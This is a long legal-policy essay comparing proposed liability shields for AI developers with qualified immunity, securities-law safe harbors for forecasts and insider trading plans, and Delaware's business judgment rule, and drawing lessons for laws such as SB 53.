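*Barnes* is also useful for AI developers because a company's final decision comes at the end of a long process. A court that looked only at the day of release might see managers with ambiguous results, an announced launch date and a competitor about to move first. If it looked further back, it might see that the company gave its testers only two weeks. The justices left open whether officers are responsible for dangers they created, but a legislature could settle the same question for developers by specifying that a company's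 self-imposed deadline is no excuse.

A "clearly established law" condition would be a bad model for AI. Courts have decided very few cases about releasing dangerous models, so earlier rulings would cover almost no releases, and the first developer would be immune. If judges could skip the question of whether the release was reasonable, the tenth developer might be immune for the same reason. A legislature that wanted to forgive honest mistakes in a new field could require a judge or regulator to decide that question even when the developer owed nothing. The objections that led to *Pearson* would have less force here, since large developers can afford thorough briefs and there would be few cases.

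A developer's liability resembles a city's more than an officer's. The Supreme Court has refused qualified immunity to cities, partly because officials don't pay the damages themselves. It has also refused it to guards at private prisons, partly because insurance makes their employers more likely to cover them. Liability should affect a developer's decisions more directly than it affects policing, because the managers who approve a release also control the testing budget. But a developer has more reason to fear ruin, since a disaster could bankrupt it, while no officer in Schwartz's study paid more than $25,000. That risk supports a limit on damages or compulsory insurance more than it supports immunity, which would leave victims with nothing.

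New York's rules are the most promising part of the police record for AI. The department wrote short prohibitions, required a report on every shot and had senior people review each one, whether or not anybody sued. A developer could do the same for each decision to release a model on inconclusive evidence, including the ones that turn out well. It would have to expect evasion, like officers' claims that their guns went off when they tripped on curbs. For example, if new models get a full review and minor updates don't, staff will have a reason to call a new model a minor update.

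## Company forecasts: two safe harbors in securities law

When an American company badly misses a published forecast, investors often sue. Two safe harbors can protect the company. Rule 175, from 1979, covers forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 covers a forecast if the company warned investors how it could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The exceptions for AI developers' risk statements in California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act closely resemble Rule 175, so its record is a useful guide to how they might work.

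### From a ban to Rule 175

Until the early 1970s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, did not let companies include forecasts in their filings. The SEC's *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994), a review of the policy, explains that officials considered forecasts inherently unreliable and expected unsophisticated investors to trust them too much. In 1969, a study group recommended keeping the ban, though it acknowledged that most investment decisions depend on estimates of future earnings.

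In 1973 the SEC decided to allow voluntary forecasts and protect them, but it took six more years to settle the details. The hardest question was who should have to prove whether a forecast was reasonable. An advisory committee wanted investors to have to prove that it was unreasonable. The SEC worried that this burden "could be insurmountable" and drafted an alternative that put it on the company. Commenters replied that such a safe harbor might be worse than none. The final rule put the burden on investors, because discovery would give them access to the company's documents.

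The current text, Code of Federal Regulations' *Liability for certain statements by issuers* (2024), has four main conditions:

- **The statement must be a forecast.** It can be a projection of revenue or earnings, a description of management's plans, a prediction of economic performance, or an assumption behind any of these.
- **It must appear in a document filed with the SEC.** A company can also protect an earlier statement by repeating it in a filing.
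- **It must have a reasonable basis.** Companies don't have to publish their assumptions, but the SEC has warned that a forecast may fail this condition if they leave out the key ones.
- **The company must have made it in good faith.** An executive who privately expects a loss cannot rely on a spreadsheet that shows a profit.

The SEC also said that a company must correct a protected forecast if later events make it false or misleading.

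### Why Rule 175 seldom ended a lawsuit

By 1994, defendants were rarely using the safe harbor. The SEC's review cites only four appeals court decisions involving it and reports four criticisms of the rule.

The most important problem was that a safe harbor for reasonable forecasts rarely ended a lawsuit early. To decide whether a forecast was reasonable, a court has to know what the company's staff believed, what data they had and how they did the calculation, and a judge usually can't resolve these questions of fact before discovery. Suppose investors claim $200 million over a forecast, and the company has a 90% chance of winning at trial but would spend $10 million defending the case to the end. Fighting would cost it $30 million on average, $20 million in expected damages plus the $10 million defense, so it is better off settling for anything less. That figure already includes the company's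 good odds at trial, so only an early dismissal would remove most of the cost.

The filing condition also excluded statements in press releases and conversations with analysts, where executives usually discuss their expectations and where most lawsuits seemed to arise. Companies complained that they couldn't write up every conversation and file it. The condition still applies. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, lists press releases and social media posts among the statements that Rule 175 does not protect.

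Critics also said the rule left companies unsure when they had to update a forecast and did not specify when a company was liable for statements by outsiders such as analysts.

Rule 175 also added little to existing law. In 1974, a federal appeals court had held that a forecast is not false merely because it fails to come true. The court asked whether the company believed the forecast and had a valid basis for it, which is nearly the same test as Rule 175's. Most suits over forecasts rely on Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. Under that rule, an investor must already prove that the company knew a forecast was baseless or was reckless about it, so a merely careless company would win without any safe harbor. Rule 175 matters more for claims over the documents a company files when it sells shares, because investors can win some of those claims without proving fraud.

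The FRONTIER Act's exception would be redundant in a similar way. SB 53's does more, since the law it qualifies also reaches honest mistakes.

A safe harbor that is rarely used in court hasn't necessarily failed, because a good one might discourage people from suing at all. But surveys of executives and investor relations staff in 1994 suggested that the threat of lawsuits was making companies reluctant to publish forecasts. Groups with an interest in fewer lawsuits ran those surveys, and the SEC described the threat as "real or perceived". Even a perceived threat can stop a company from publishing forecasts when it has no duty to publish them.

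### Proposals for something stronger

The SEC's review collected several suggested replacements. John Coffee, a law professor, proposed protecting any forecast that came with clear and specific warnings, even if it had no reasonable basis, because the reasonable-basis condition so often prevented early dismissal of lawsuits. Courts were already moving in this direction. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, several federal appeals courts had held that good warnings could make it unreasonable for an investor to rely on a forecast, and some required the warnings to address the particular forecast.

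Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, suggested that investors should have to prove that a company actually knew its projection was false.

SEC commissioner Carter Beese wanted to keep the reasonableness standard but make it quicker to check. A company would collect the data behind each projection in a binder. If investors sued, the company would give the binder to the judge, and the investors would have to show why the projection had lacked a proper factual basis when the company made it. If they couldn't, the judge would dismiss the case without further discovery.

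### The 1995 Act

Congress adopted versions of Coffee's and Grundfest's ideas together. Section 78u-5 of the U.S. Code protects a forecast if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results different.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision.
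- The investor can't prove that the person who made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. If a company made it, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

A company needs to meet only one of these conditions. It still wins without a warning if its executives were reckless but did not know that the forecast was false. If it gave an adequate warning, it may win even if they did know. *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, a law review article, argues that adequate warnings are a complete defense regardless of what the company knew. The SEC has urged courts to consider whether a company knew of past events that undermined its warning.

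| | Rule 175 | The 1995 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecasts? | Those in SEC filings | Written or spoken |
| On what condition? | Reasonable basis and good faith | Adequate warnings, immateriality, or no proof of actual knowledge |
| Against whose claims? | Investors' and the SEC's | Investors' only |
| Can a judge decide early? | Seldom | Often, by reading the warnings |
| Must the company correct an outdated forecast? | Yes, if it has become misleading | The Act creates no duty to update |

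The Act requires a judge considering an early dismissal to look at the warnings, and it pauses most discovery while a judge considers a later motion based on the safe harbor. A spoken forecast qualifies if the speaker refers listeners to a written document containing the warnings.

Congress also excluded situations in which exaggeration seemed especially likely or dangerous, including a company's first sale of shares to the public, offers to buy out shareholders, and statements by companies that issue penny stock. A company loses the protection for three years after certain convictions or court orders for securities fraud.

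In *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1998), Rosen, a lawyer who defended companies in such cases, argues that the Act mostly wrote existing court decisions into a statute. But Rosen also says Congress wanted to change the law so that judges could dismiss a case without examining the executives' state of mind or the reasonableness of their assumptions.

### Did companies publish more forecasts?

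The main evidence that the Act worked comes from *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001), a study of 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act, more of these companies issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been more likely to be sued, as one would expect if the Act caused it.

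Critics of the Act had predicted that executives would use their new freedom to publish overly optimistic forecasts. The study found no significant change in the size of forecast errors or in the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low. Stanford Business School (1998) describes an earlier version, which compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Most of the growth in forecasts consisted of good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. Companies, especially in computing and software, also gave more precise figures.

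Rosen objected that the Stanford version did not identify any company or quote any document, so nobody could check it. Rosen and three colleagues had studied the filings of more than 60 companies and found that the Act had little effect on written forecasts. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the SEC also concluded that companies had not used the safe harbor to publish more or better forecasts. Part of the disagreement may come from looking in different places, since companies often announce earnings forecasts outside their formal filings. Lawyers also had reasons to be cautious in the early years, because courts had said little about the new conditions and investors could still sue in state courts, where the federal safe harbor did not apply. Congress moved most large securities fraud suits to federal court in late 1998.

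Johnson and colleagues compared the periods before and after a single change in the law, which limits what they could show. Technology companies were doing well in 1996 and would have had more good news to forecast anyway. The finding about accuracy also covers only forecasts of earnings and sales. A company that forecasts next quarter's sales will publish the actual figure a few months later, and investors will remember if the forecast was wrong. That check probably did at least as much as the law to keep forecasts honest.

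Later evidence suggests that the shield does reduce lawsuits. Earlier research had linked a positive tone in companies' descriptions of themselves to a higher risk of being sued. *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?* (Cazier, Merkley and Treu, 2019) found that this link was much weaker when the positive language concerned the future. On average, forward-looking language had no significant link to lawsuits, but it did in two federal circuits whose courts had narrowed the safe harbor. This difference is good evidence that the law is the cause, although companies in different regions may differ in other ways.

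The suits that remained also seemed to depend more on evidence of wrongdoing. *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson, 2007) found that measures of questionable accounting were related to the outcomes of suits after the Act but not before. Unusual share sales by executives, however, predicted outcomes only before the Act. The paper concluded that the law had discouraged frivolous suits. But the Act made many other changes, including stricter requirements for the investor's initial complaint, so these results can't be attributed to the safe harbor alone.

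### Boilerplate warnings

Making protection depend on warnings gave companies a reason to write many of them. Congress anticipated this, and Mondaq's *Informing the Investor Stifling the Shareholder Suit* quotes the committee that wrote the final text as saying that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Courts have partly enforced this. According to Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a warning that would apply to any company is inadequate. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* adds that a company can't warn that something might happen when it is already happening.

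The SEC declined to describe a good warning. At a 1997 conference, Brian Lane, a senior SEC official, told Rosen that approving an example would mean "handing a get-out-of-jail-free card" to companies, and that criticizing one would get a company sued. Rosen thought the SEC's reluctance made companies timid. But Lane's worry was reasonable, because companies would probably have copied any approved wording.

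Companies copied each other's warnings instead, and it seems to have worked. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) found that courts were more likely to accept longer and more generic warnings under the safe harbor. SEC staff, who review filings, were also less likely to object to standard wording. A company that briefly and frankly described its three biggest problems would apparently have taken a greater legal risk than one that listed forty problems common to all companies.

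*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies added warnings when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove them when it fell. But it also found that companies especially likely to face a lawsuit updated their warnings more often and wrote them more readably, which suggests that the safe harbor encouraged some real effort while warnings were voluntary.

In 2005 the SEC began requiring companies to include a section on risks in their annual reports. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors*, compared companies' warnings before and after the change. When disclosure was voluntary, the companies at greatest risk of being sued wrote the most informative warnings. After it became mandatory, the differences between companies mostly disappeared, and the high-risk companies' warnings were no longer significantly more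 informative.

The mandate also had an effect the SEC didn't intend. HKUST's *How Cautionary Language Help Companies Avoid Lawsuits and Encourage Information* (2022) reports that companies that had not previously listed their risks began making more forward-looking statements, particularly positive ones, once they were required to list them. The researchers think managers were taking advantage of the legal protection the new warnings provided. They found that investors were better informed overall, even though the filings filled up with apparent boilerplate. A boilerplate warning may therefore be worth tolerating if it leads the company to publish a useful forecast.

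Companies also write boilerplate for reasons unrelated to this safe harbor. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) studied initial public offerings, which the 1995 Act does not protect, and found plenty of boilerplate there too. According to the article, standard text lets a company hide sensitive information or avoid investigating its own risks. Courts' older doctrine about warnings still applies to those offerings, so legal protection could be part of the reason, but boilerplate would probably survive a repeal of the Act.

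An experiment by Asay and Hales (2017) tested how disclaimers affect ordinary investors. Participants who read a disclaimer understood that the forecasts might be unreliable, but there was little evidence that they gave the forecasts less weight when valuing the company. After losing money, however, they felt less wronged and less entitled to compensation than participants who had not read one. The disclaimer therefore did more to protect the company than the investor. Participants still felt more wronged when there was evidence that managers had known the statements were false, and Asay and Hales took this as support for courts that have narrowed the safe harbor.

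### SPACs, where exaggeration pays

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a company with no business of its own that sells shares to the public and then looks for a private company to merge with. The merger makes the private company publicly traded without an initial public offering of its own. The SPAC's founders typically receive about a fifth of its shares, which become worthless if no merger happens before a deadline. The private company wants a high valuation, so everyone negotiating the deal benefits from an optimistic forecast, and many of them can sell their shares before anyone learns whether it was right.

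The 1995 Act should have excluded SPAC mergers, since it does not protect first sales of shares or "blank check" companies. But the SEC's definition of a blank check company covered only those that sold penny stock, and SPACs priced their shares too high to count. Companies also argued that a merger was not a first sale. According to JD Supra, SPACs and the companies they bought commonly published financial projections, while companies going public in the usual way typically did not, because they lacked the 1995 Act's protection.

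The two routes to the stock market allow a rough comparison of the two safe harbors. A company selling its first shares in the usual way can rely on Rule 175 for forecasts in its filings, but this has not led such companies to publish any. A company merging with a SPAC could rely on the safe harbor for forecasts that carry warnings, and usually published forecasts for several years ahead. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor et al., 2022) found that only about a third of these companies met their revenue projections, and that results were worse for years further ahead. Pomerantz (2024), a law firm that sues companies on behalf of investors, also says the forecasts have "by and large not panned out".

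The comparison is imperfect because SPACs attracted younger companies, some of which had no revenue yet and would have been hard to forecast under any rule. But it is consistent with the different incentives of SPACs and the technology companies that Johnson and colleagues studied. An established company usually wants investors to believe its next forecast too, and its executives will probably still be there to explain a missed forecast. In a SPAC merger, the forecast matters mainly once, before shareholders vote on the deal.

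The SEC ended the protection in January 2024 by redefining "blank check company" to include SPACs, as the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024) explains. SEC (2024) also required companies in these mergers to publish all the material assumptions behind their projections, and made the private company responsible for statements about it in the SPAC's documents. SPACs can still publish forecasts, but they now face roughly the same legal risk as companies that go public in the usual way.

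### Trading plans that executives could cancel

A second safe harbor in securities law protects share sales by company insiders. Executives often receive much of their pay in shares, but they nearly always have important information that the public doesn't, and the law forbids them to trade on it. Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, lets them schedule trades in advance. If an executive sets up a written plan in good faith while holding no inside information, the later trades are protected even if the executive has acquired some by then.

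One weakness was that nothing required a delay before the first trade, so an executive who expected bad news could adopt a plan and sell within days. Another was that an executive could cancel a plan before a scheduled sale because of secret good news. This did not count as insider trading because cancelling involves no trade.

The accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer studied these plans in 2009. Executives' sales under them tended to come after the share price rose and before it fell, and executives with plans did better than colleagues at the same companies who traded without them. A substantial share of new plans began shortly before bad news came out, and executives tended to cancel plans before good news. Sales under a fixed schedule should not do better than chance on average, so this is fairly strong evidence that some executives used the plans strategically, though it can't establish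 what any individual knew.

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions. Directors and senior officers must now usually wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first trade, and must certify at adoption that they have no inside information. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans and single-trade plans, and required companies to report when directors and officers adopt or cancel plans. The waiting period is probably the most useful change, because most of what an executive knows today will be public in three months and because a waiting period, unlike good faith, is easy to check.

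A developer's frontier AI framework works somewhat like a trading plan if it sets out, before testing, which results would prevent a release. Protection for following the framework would be worth much less if the developer could rewrite it after seeing the results. SB 53 lets a developer publish an amended framework up to 30 days after changing it. A legislature that wanted to protect developers who follow their frameworks could borrow the waiting period for trading plans and apply only the version in force when testing began.

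### Would the AI exceptions encourage candor?

Suppose the company with the inconclusive biology tests is describing its filters. It could write that it uses strong safeguards and assesses risks regularly, or it could write that the filters blocked 97% of 2,000 dangerous requests in testing and that it could not determine whether the remaining 3% would help a novice. The exception protects the detailed version, even if it contains an error, as long as the company did the tests competently and believed the results.

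The exception therefore makes candor less risky, but a vague statement is still safer, because it is hard to prove that a claim of "strong safeguards" is false. A company will publish the details only if it wants to or the law requires it. Technology companies wanted to publish forecasts because investors rewarded them for it. An AI developer that publishes an inconclusive test result gains some trust, but it may also alarm customers and help its competitors.

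Companies may change what they disclose when they fear a lawsuit over their statements. *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions* (Robinson, Skinner and Wang, 2023) examined seven lawsuits over companies' environmental claims. After each suit, other companies in the same industry talked relatively more about future environmental plans in their calls with investors and less about what they had already done. Their plans also extended further into the future. They became more likely to announce emissions targets and less likely to report past emissions. The study found no evidence that their actual emissions changed. Seven suits is a small sample, but the study found no such shift around randomly chosen dates or after environmental suits that didn't concern disclosure.

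The equivalent in AI would be replacing test results with promises about how the company will manage more powerful models someday. The 1995 Act would encourage this because it protects predictions but not statements about the present. Rosen describes a case against the airline ValuJet in which a court refused to apply the safe harbor to statements related to the company's safety record because the investors were complaining about existing facts. The AI exceptions give a reasonable, honest mistake about last month's test the same protection as a mistaken prediction, so developers have less reason to discuss distant plans instead of test results.

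Rule 175 was nearly useless in court mainly because companies couldn't use it to end investors' lawsuits early. That weakness also matters less under SB 53. Only the state attorney general can enforce its ban, with penalties of up to $1 million, so a developer faces much less pressure to settle a weak case. A developer might still want to keep Beese's binder, recording the tests and assumptions behind each claim before publishing it, so that an attorney general could quickly see whether the claim was reasonable. But the record might later help victims who sued over a disaster, and a developer that feared this might record less.

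A warning-based exception for AI would be a mistake. Every developer could write that its models might cause catastrophic harm and that its safeguards might fail. That warning would be true and would protect the company, but it wouldn't help anyone identify which models are dangerous. Protecting every claim except knowing falsehoods would be little better, because developers under pressure to release would have no legal reason to check their claims before making them. SPAC projections show what can happen when the people making the claims gain from optimism and expect to be gone before the results come in.

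But the reasonableness exception lacks the check that probably kept technology companies' forecasts accurate. Outside researchers can test a claim about filters within days, but nobody can test a claim that the overall risk of a catastrophe is low, except by waiting to see whether one happens. Developers are likely to be most careful about claims that others can test, and they may also prefer to avoid making them, since only those claims can embarrass them. An exception can't solve this, but a law can if it requires developers to publish the tests they ran, the results and the remaining uncertainties, and to correct a claim when they learn it is wrong, as the SEC required for forecasts under Rule 175.

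## Company directors: the business judgment rule

American company directors rarely pay damages for a decision that turns out badly, even if it costs their company billions of dollars. The main reason is the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess directors who were informed, had no personal stake in the decision and acted in good faith. The business judgment rule is a closer model than Rule 175 or the 1995 Act for a shield covering the release of an AI model, because it protects decisions rather than a company's forecasts.

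The leading cases come from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Shareholders who object to a decision often bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

### What a judge reviews

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) describes the rule as a rebuttable presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company.

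Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* reproduces a 2013 opinion that separates what the law expects of directors from what a court will enforce. Directors are supposed to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take. But a court won't hold them liable for being poorly informed unless they were grossly negligent, and it will uphold an informed decision that had any rational basis. Judges therefore look mainly at how the directors decided, including what they read and whom they asked.

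The presumption disappears if most of the directors have a personal interest in the decision. They must then prove that the deal was fair in both process and price, and honestly believing it was fair is not enough. An intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, covers situations such as the sale of a company, where directors might favor their own jobs without quite realizing it. It requires them to show that they acted reasonably.

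### Why judges hold back

Hamermesh and Strine (2017) give two reasons for the rule. First, a careful decision can still fail, because risk and reward tend to go together in business. Second, judges, who are trained in law, may be bad at telling whether a failed decision was made with too little thought, especially since how much time to spend on a decision is itself a business judgment. Hindsight bias makes both problems worse.

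Judges' lack of business expertise can't fully explain the business judgment rule, because judges aren't doctors either and still hear malpractice cases. Truth on the Market's *In Defense of Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* (2011) points out that courts do so knowing that malpractice judgments discourage some doctors from practicing. It explains the rule by arguing that directors tend to be more cautious than shareholders want, and that protecting directors encourages them to take more risks.

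Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a project with an even chance of returning $300 million or nothing. On average the project gains $50 million. An investor with small stakes in a hundred companies wants all of them to take bets like this, since the gains should outweigh the losses. A director who might have to repay the $100 million personally, and who would receive only a small share of any profit, would turn the project down.

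### The $55 price and the two-hour meeting

Trans Union's chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. On September 20, 1980, Van Gorkom called a board meeting without telling most of the directors what it was about, and described the deal in a 20-minute talk. The directors had no documents, and Van Gorkom had never read the merger agreement. The board approved the sale after two hours, although there was no emergency.

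The Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. The high price did not excuse them, because several of them believed that the market undervalued the company, so comparing the offer with the market price showed little about what the company was worth. The finance chief had told them that $55 was within a fair range, but nobody asked the obvious question of why it was at the bottom. He would have said that his figures were rough and that he had tested only whether a buyer could finance the purchase out of the company's own cash flow. Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 to Pritzker on the basis of a similar calculation.

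The directors argued that they had reconsidered the deal in October and January, so the court should count what they learned then. The court considered only the information reasonably available on September 20. The rule against hindsight usually protects directors, but here it worked against them. The case is still consistent with *Barnes v. Felix*, in which the justices considered events before the officer's decision, not after it.

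A dissenting judge thought the directors' long familiarity with Trans Union had prepared them to decide quickly. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review comment on the case, argues that this familiarity didn't give them any estimate of the company's value. It also predicts that boards will respond with more formal procedures, such as advance notice, supporting documents and expensive advice from investment bankers. The court had said that outside valuations weren't required, but a board worried about liability has good reason to buy one anyway.

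This is the main danger of protecting people for following a good process: it can encourage documents that nobody reads, much as the 1995 Act encouraged boilerplate warnings. The Delaware court avoided rewarding such documents by asking what the directors would have learned if they had asked questions. Directors of the company with the inconclusive biology tests could similarly ask what the tests were designed to measure. If the tests measured only whether the model answered questions correctly, the directors would learn little from a report that it had "passed" about whether it could help a novice.

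### Delaware lets companies waive the damages

According to Open Casebook, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the only case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for carelessness. Directors' insurance premiums soared after the decision. The legislature responded in 1986 by letting companies adopt charter clauses that eliminate those damages, and such clauses are now standard.

Delaware Code's current *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) doesn't let a company waive damages for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Senior officers became eligible for the waiver in August 2022, but it doesn't cover them in suits brought on the company's behalf. According to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*, waiving officers' damages does not stop a court from issuing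 an injunction. A judge can still block a careless merger before it happens, which may help shareholders more than damages would.

Directors of a company with a waiver can be grossly negligent and owe no damages. But the waiver covers only their liability to the company and its shareholders, not to customers or strangers whom the company injures. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected AI developers against claims from anyone.

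### The duty to monitor safety

Shareholders suing directors over neglect try to prove bad faith, because a company can't waive liability for it. They rely on *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware decision about directors' duty to oversee their company. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors act in bad faith if they never set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they set one up and consciously ignored it. Judges have called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

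In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors found problems at its plants, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the shareholder's complaint alleged that the board did not discuss them until after the first product recall in February 2015. Three people died in the outbreak.

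The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants regularly, and that the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits. The court held that this did not show that the board itself had tried to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made little except ice cream. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The ruling only let the suit continue, and at that stage the court had to accept the shareholder's account.

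An earlier suit against General Motors' directors, over defects that killed some of its customers, shows how little the test demands. The suit failed because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders complained only that it should have been a better one.

A board that makes no effort to inform itself does fail the test. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders' claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Taking the shareholders' allegations as true, she found that the board had no reporting system for airplane safety and had ignored a red flag (Kramer Levin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Caremark Claim to Proceed Against Boeing Directors*). She was also willing to infer that events favorable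 to the board hadn't happened if its documents didn't mention them (Radin, 2021, *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*).

That inference gives companies the opposite incentive from the one in Viscusi's experiments, where mock jurors punished a company more heavily for analyzing a risk. A director facing a *Caremark* claim needs records showing that the board asked about safety. The same records might hurt the company in a suit by victims, so a developer's directors and its trial lawyers could disagree about what to record.

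The suit against the directors settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts Boeing's costs from the crashes at about $22.5 billion by 2020, so the settlement recovered about 1% of them. The settlement compensated Boeing, and the passengers' families had to bring their own claims.

### When states made shareholder suits harder

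Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* explains that boards usually refuse because most of their members would be defendants. The laws left directors' duties unchanged but made them much harder to enforce.

States adopted the laws in different years, so economists can compare how companies changed after their state passed one with how companies elsewhere changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that hit all companies equally, such as a recession. The results can still be misleading if the states that passed these laws were already changing in other ways.

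Appel (2015) found that companies covered by the laws made more use of rules that entrench managers or limit shareholders' influence, such as electing only part of the board each year. These companies also had fewer large institutional shareholders. But Lin, Liu and Manso (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies invested more in research and development after the laws passed. The companies also produced more patents in technologies new to them, more patents that other inventors cited heavily, and more valuable patents overall.

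These findings are compatible, because managers who fear lawsuits less may use their freedom both to experiment and to protect their jobs. Whether shareholders gain overall is unclear. National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?* describes a study by Nguyen, Phan and Lee in which companies' value rose after the laws. Lenders, however, seem to have become more worried, since *Shareholder Litigation Rights and the Cost of Debt* (2017) found that the laws significantly increased companies' borrowing costs.

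Nevada went further in 2001 by changing the standard for liability. Directors and officers of Nevada companies are by default liable for breaching their duties only if they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, according to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). The change applied to every company incorporated in the state, without a shareholder vote.

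Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change. Nevada companies lost value, especially those where shareholders already had weak protection. Their operating performance worsened, and chief executives' pay depended less on results. The companies also had to correct more errors in their published accounts. This last finding is the most relevant to safety because it suggests that the change made companies more careless, even about unintentional mistakes.

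Eldar (2017) argues in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* that Donelson and Yust used limited data and misunderstood the law. Eldar cites research in which Nevada companies had a higher market value relative to their assets than companies incorporated elsewhere. Eldar also cites a study of a company whose share price barely reacted to its move to Nevada, but a single company is very weak evidence. The market value comparison is hard to interpret because companies choose where to incorporate, and those that choose Nevada may differ in other ways. Nevada's 2001 change partly avoids this problem because it applied to companies already incorporated there.

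Delaware and Texas have since moved toward Nevada's approach. *Nevada v. Delaware* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that Delaware has narrowed judges' review of self-dealing, Texas lets companies opt in to Nevada-style protection, and Nevada has extended its own protection to controlling shareholders. States compete this way because a company can choose which state's corporate law governs its directors. An AI developer can't as easily choose which law applies to the people it injures, since those injured in another state can often sue under that state's law.

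None of these studies measured injuries to people outside the company. The finding on research and development could have good or bad implications for AI. More ambitious research benefits shareholders and often everyone else, but an ambitious release could also expose the public to a dangerous model.

### Who agreed to the risk?

Shareholders chose to invest in the company, and they receive the profits when its risks pay off. They can spread their money across many companies and sell shares in one whose directors seem careless. The victims of an attack that used an AI model would have had none of these choices or benefits.

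Courts have long made a similar distinction between honest mistakes. StudyBuddy Pro's *Joy v. North* quotes a 1982 opinion that contrasts a driver who misjudges a distance and hits a pedestrian with a corporate officer who misjudges consumer tastes. The driver will probably have to pay, but the officer almost never will. One difference is that the pedestrian had no stake in the trip.

The business judgment rule also gives directors no reason to give full weight to harm to outsiders. Delaware judge Laster wrote that directors owe their duties to the company and its own shareholders, a point so basic that no earlier judge had felt the need to state it. Harm to outsiders therefore matters to the board mostly for what it costs the company.

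Suppose a company worth $2 billion could earn $50 million by releasing its model without the safeguard, with a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Even if courts made it pay every time, its shareholders would lose only $20 million on average, because they can't lose more than the $2 billion. The victims would bear the other $80 million of the average loss. Diversified shareholders would want directors to take this bet, just as they would want them to fund the $100 million project, but in that case the shareholders bore all of the loss themselves.

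Shareholders' consent is weaker than this suggests. Many people own shares through a pension fund that they didn't choose, and Nevada's shareholders had no vote in 2001. They could sell, but only at a lower price if Donelson and Yust are right. A defender of AI shields could add that the public shares in the gains, for example through medical research. Those gains are a good reason to let developers release useful models, and negligence law already takes them into account, but they don't explain why the people injured by a careless release should bear the losses so that everyone else can benefit.

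### Rewarding a careful process anyway

The best reply is that the case for judging how a decision was made doesn't depend on who suffers the loss. Hindsight distorts a jury's view of a disaster whether the victims are investors or strangers, and judges lack expertise in virology just as they do in mergers. A developer that looks for evidence, listens to people who disagree and records its reasons will probably make fewer dangerous decisions, so outsiders also benefit if the law rewards that behavior.

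This reply justifies giving credit for a careful process, but not necessarily full immunity. Corporate law protects directors as individuals while leaving the company liable to outsiders. An AI statute could likewise protect the staff and directors who made a careful decision, or spare the company punitive damages, while still letting victims recover their losses from the company.

A careful process would also have to consider the right interests. The Trans Union directors would probably have avoided liability if they had studied the price thoroughly, because the price was what mattered to the shareholders they served. An AI developer's board could study a release just as thoroughly and conclude, correctly, that a small risk of mass deaths was worth taking for its shareholders. To avoid protecting that decision, a safe harbor would need to require the company to estimate the harm to outsiders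 and weigh it in full, including harm it could never afford to compensate.

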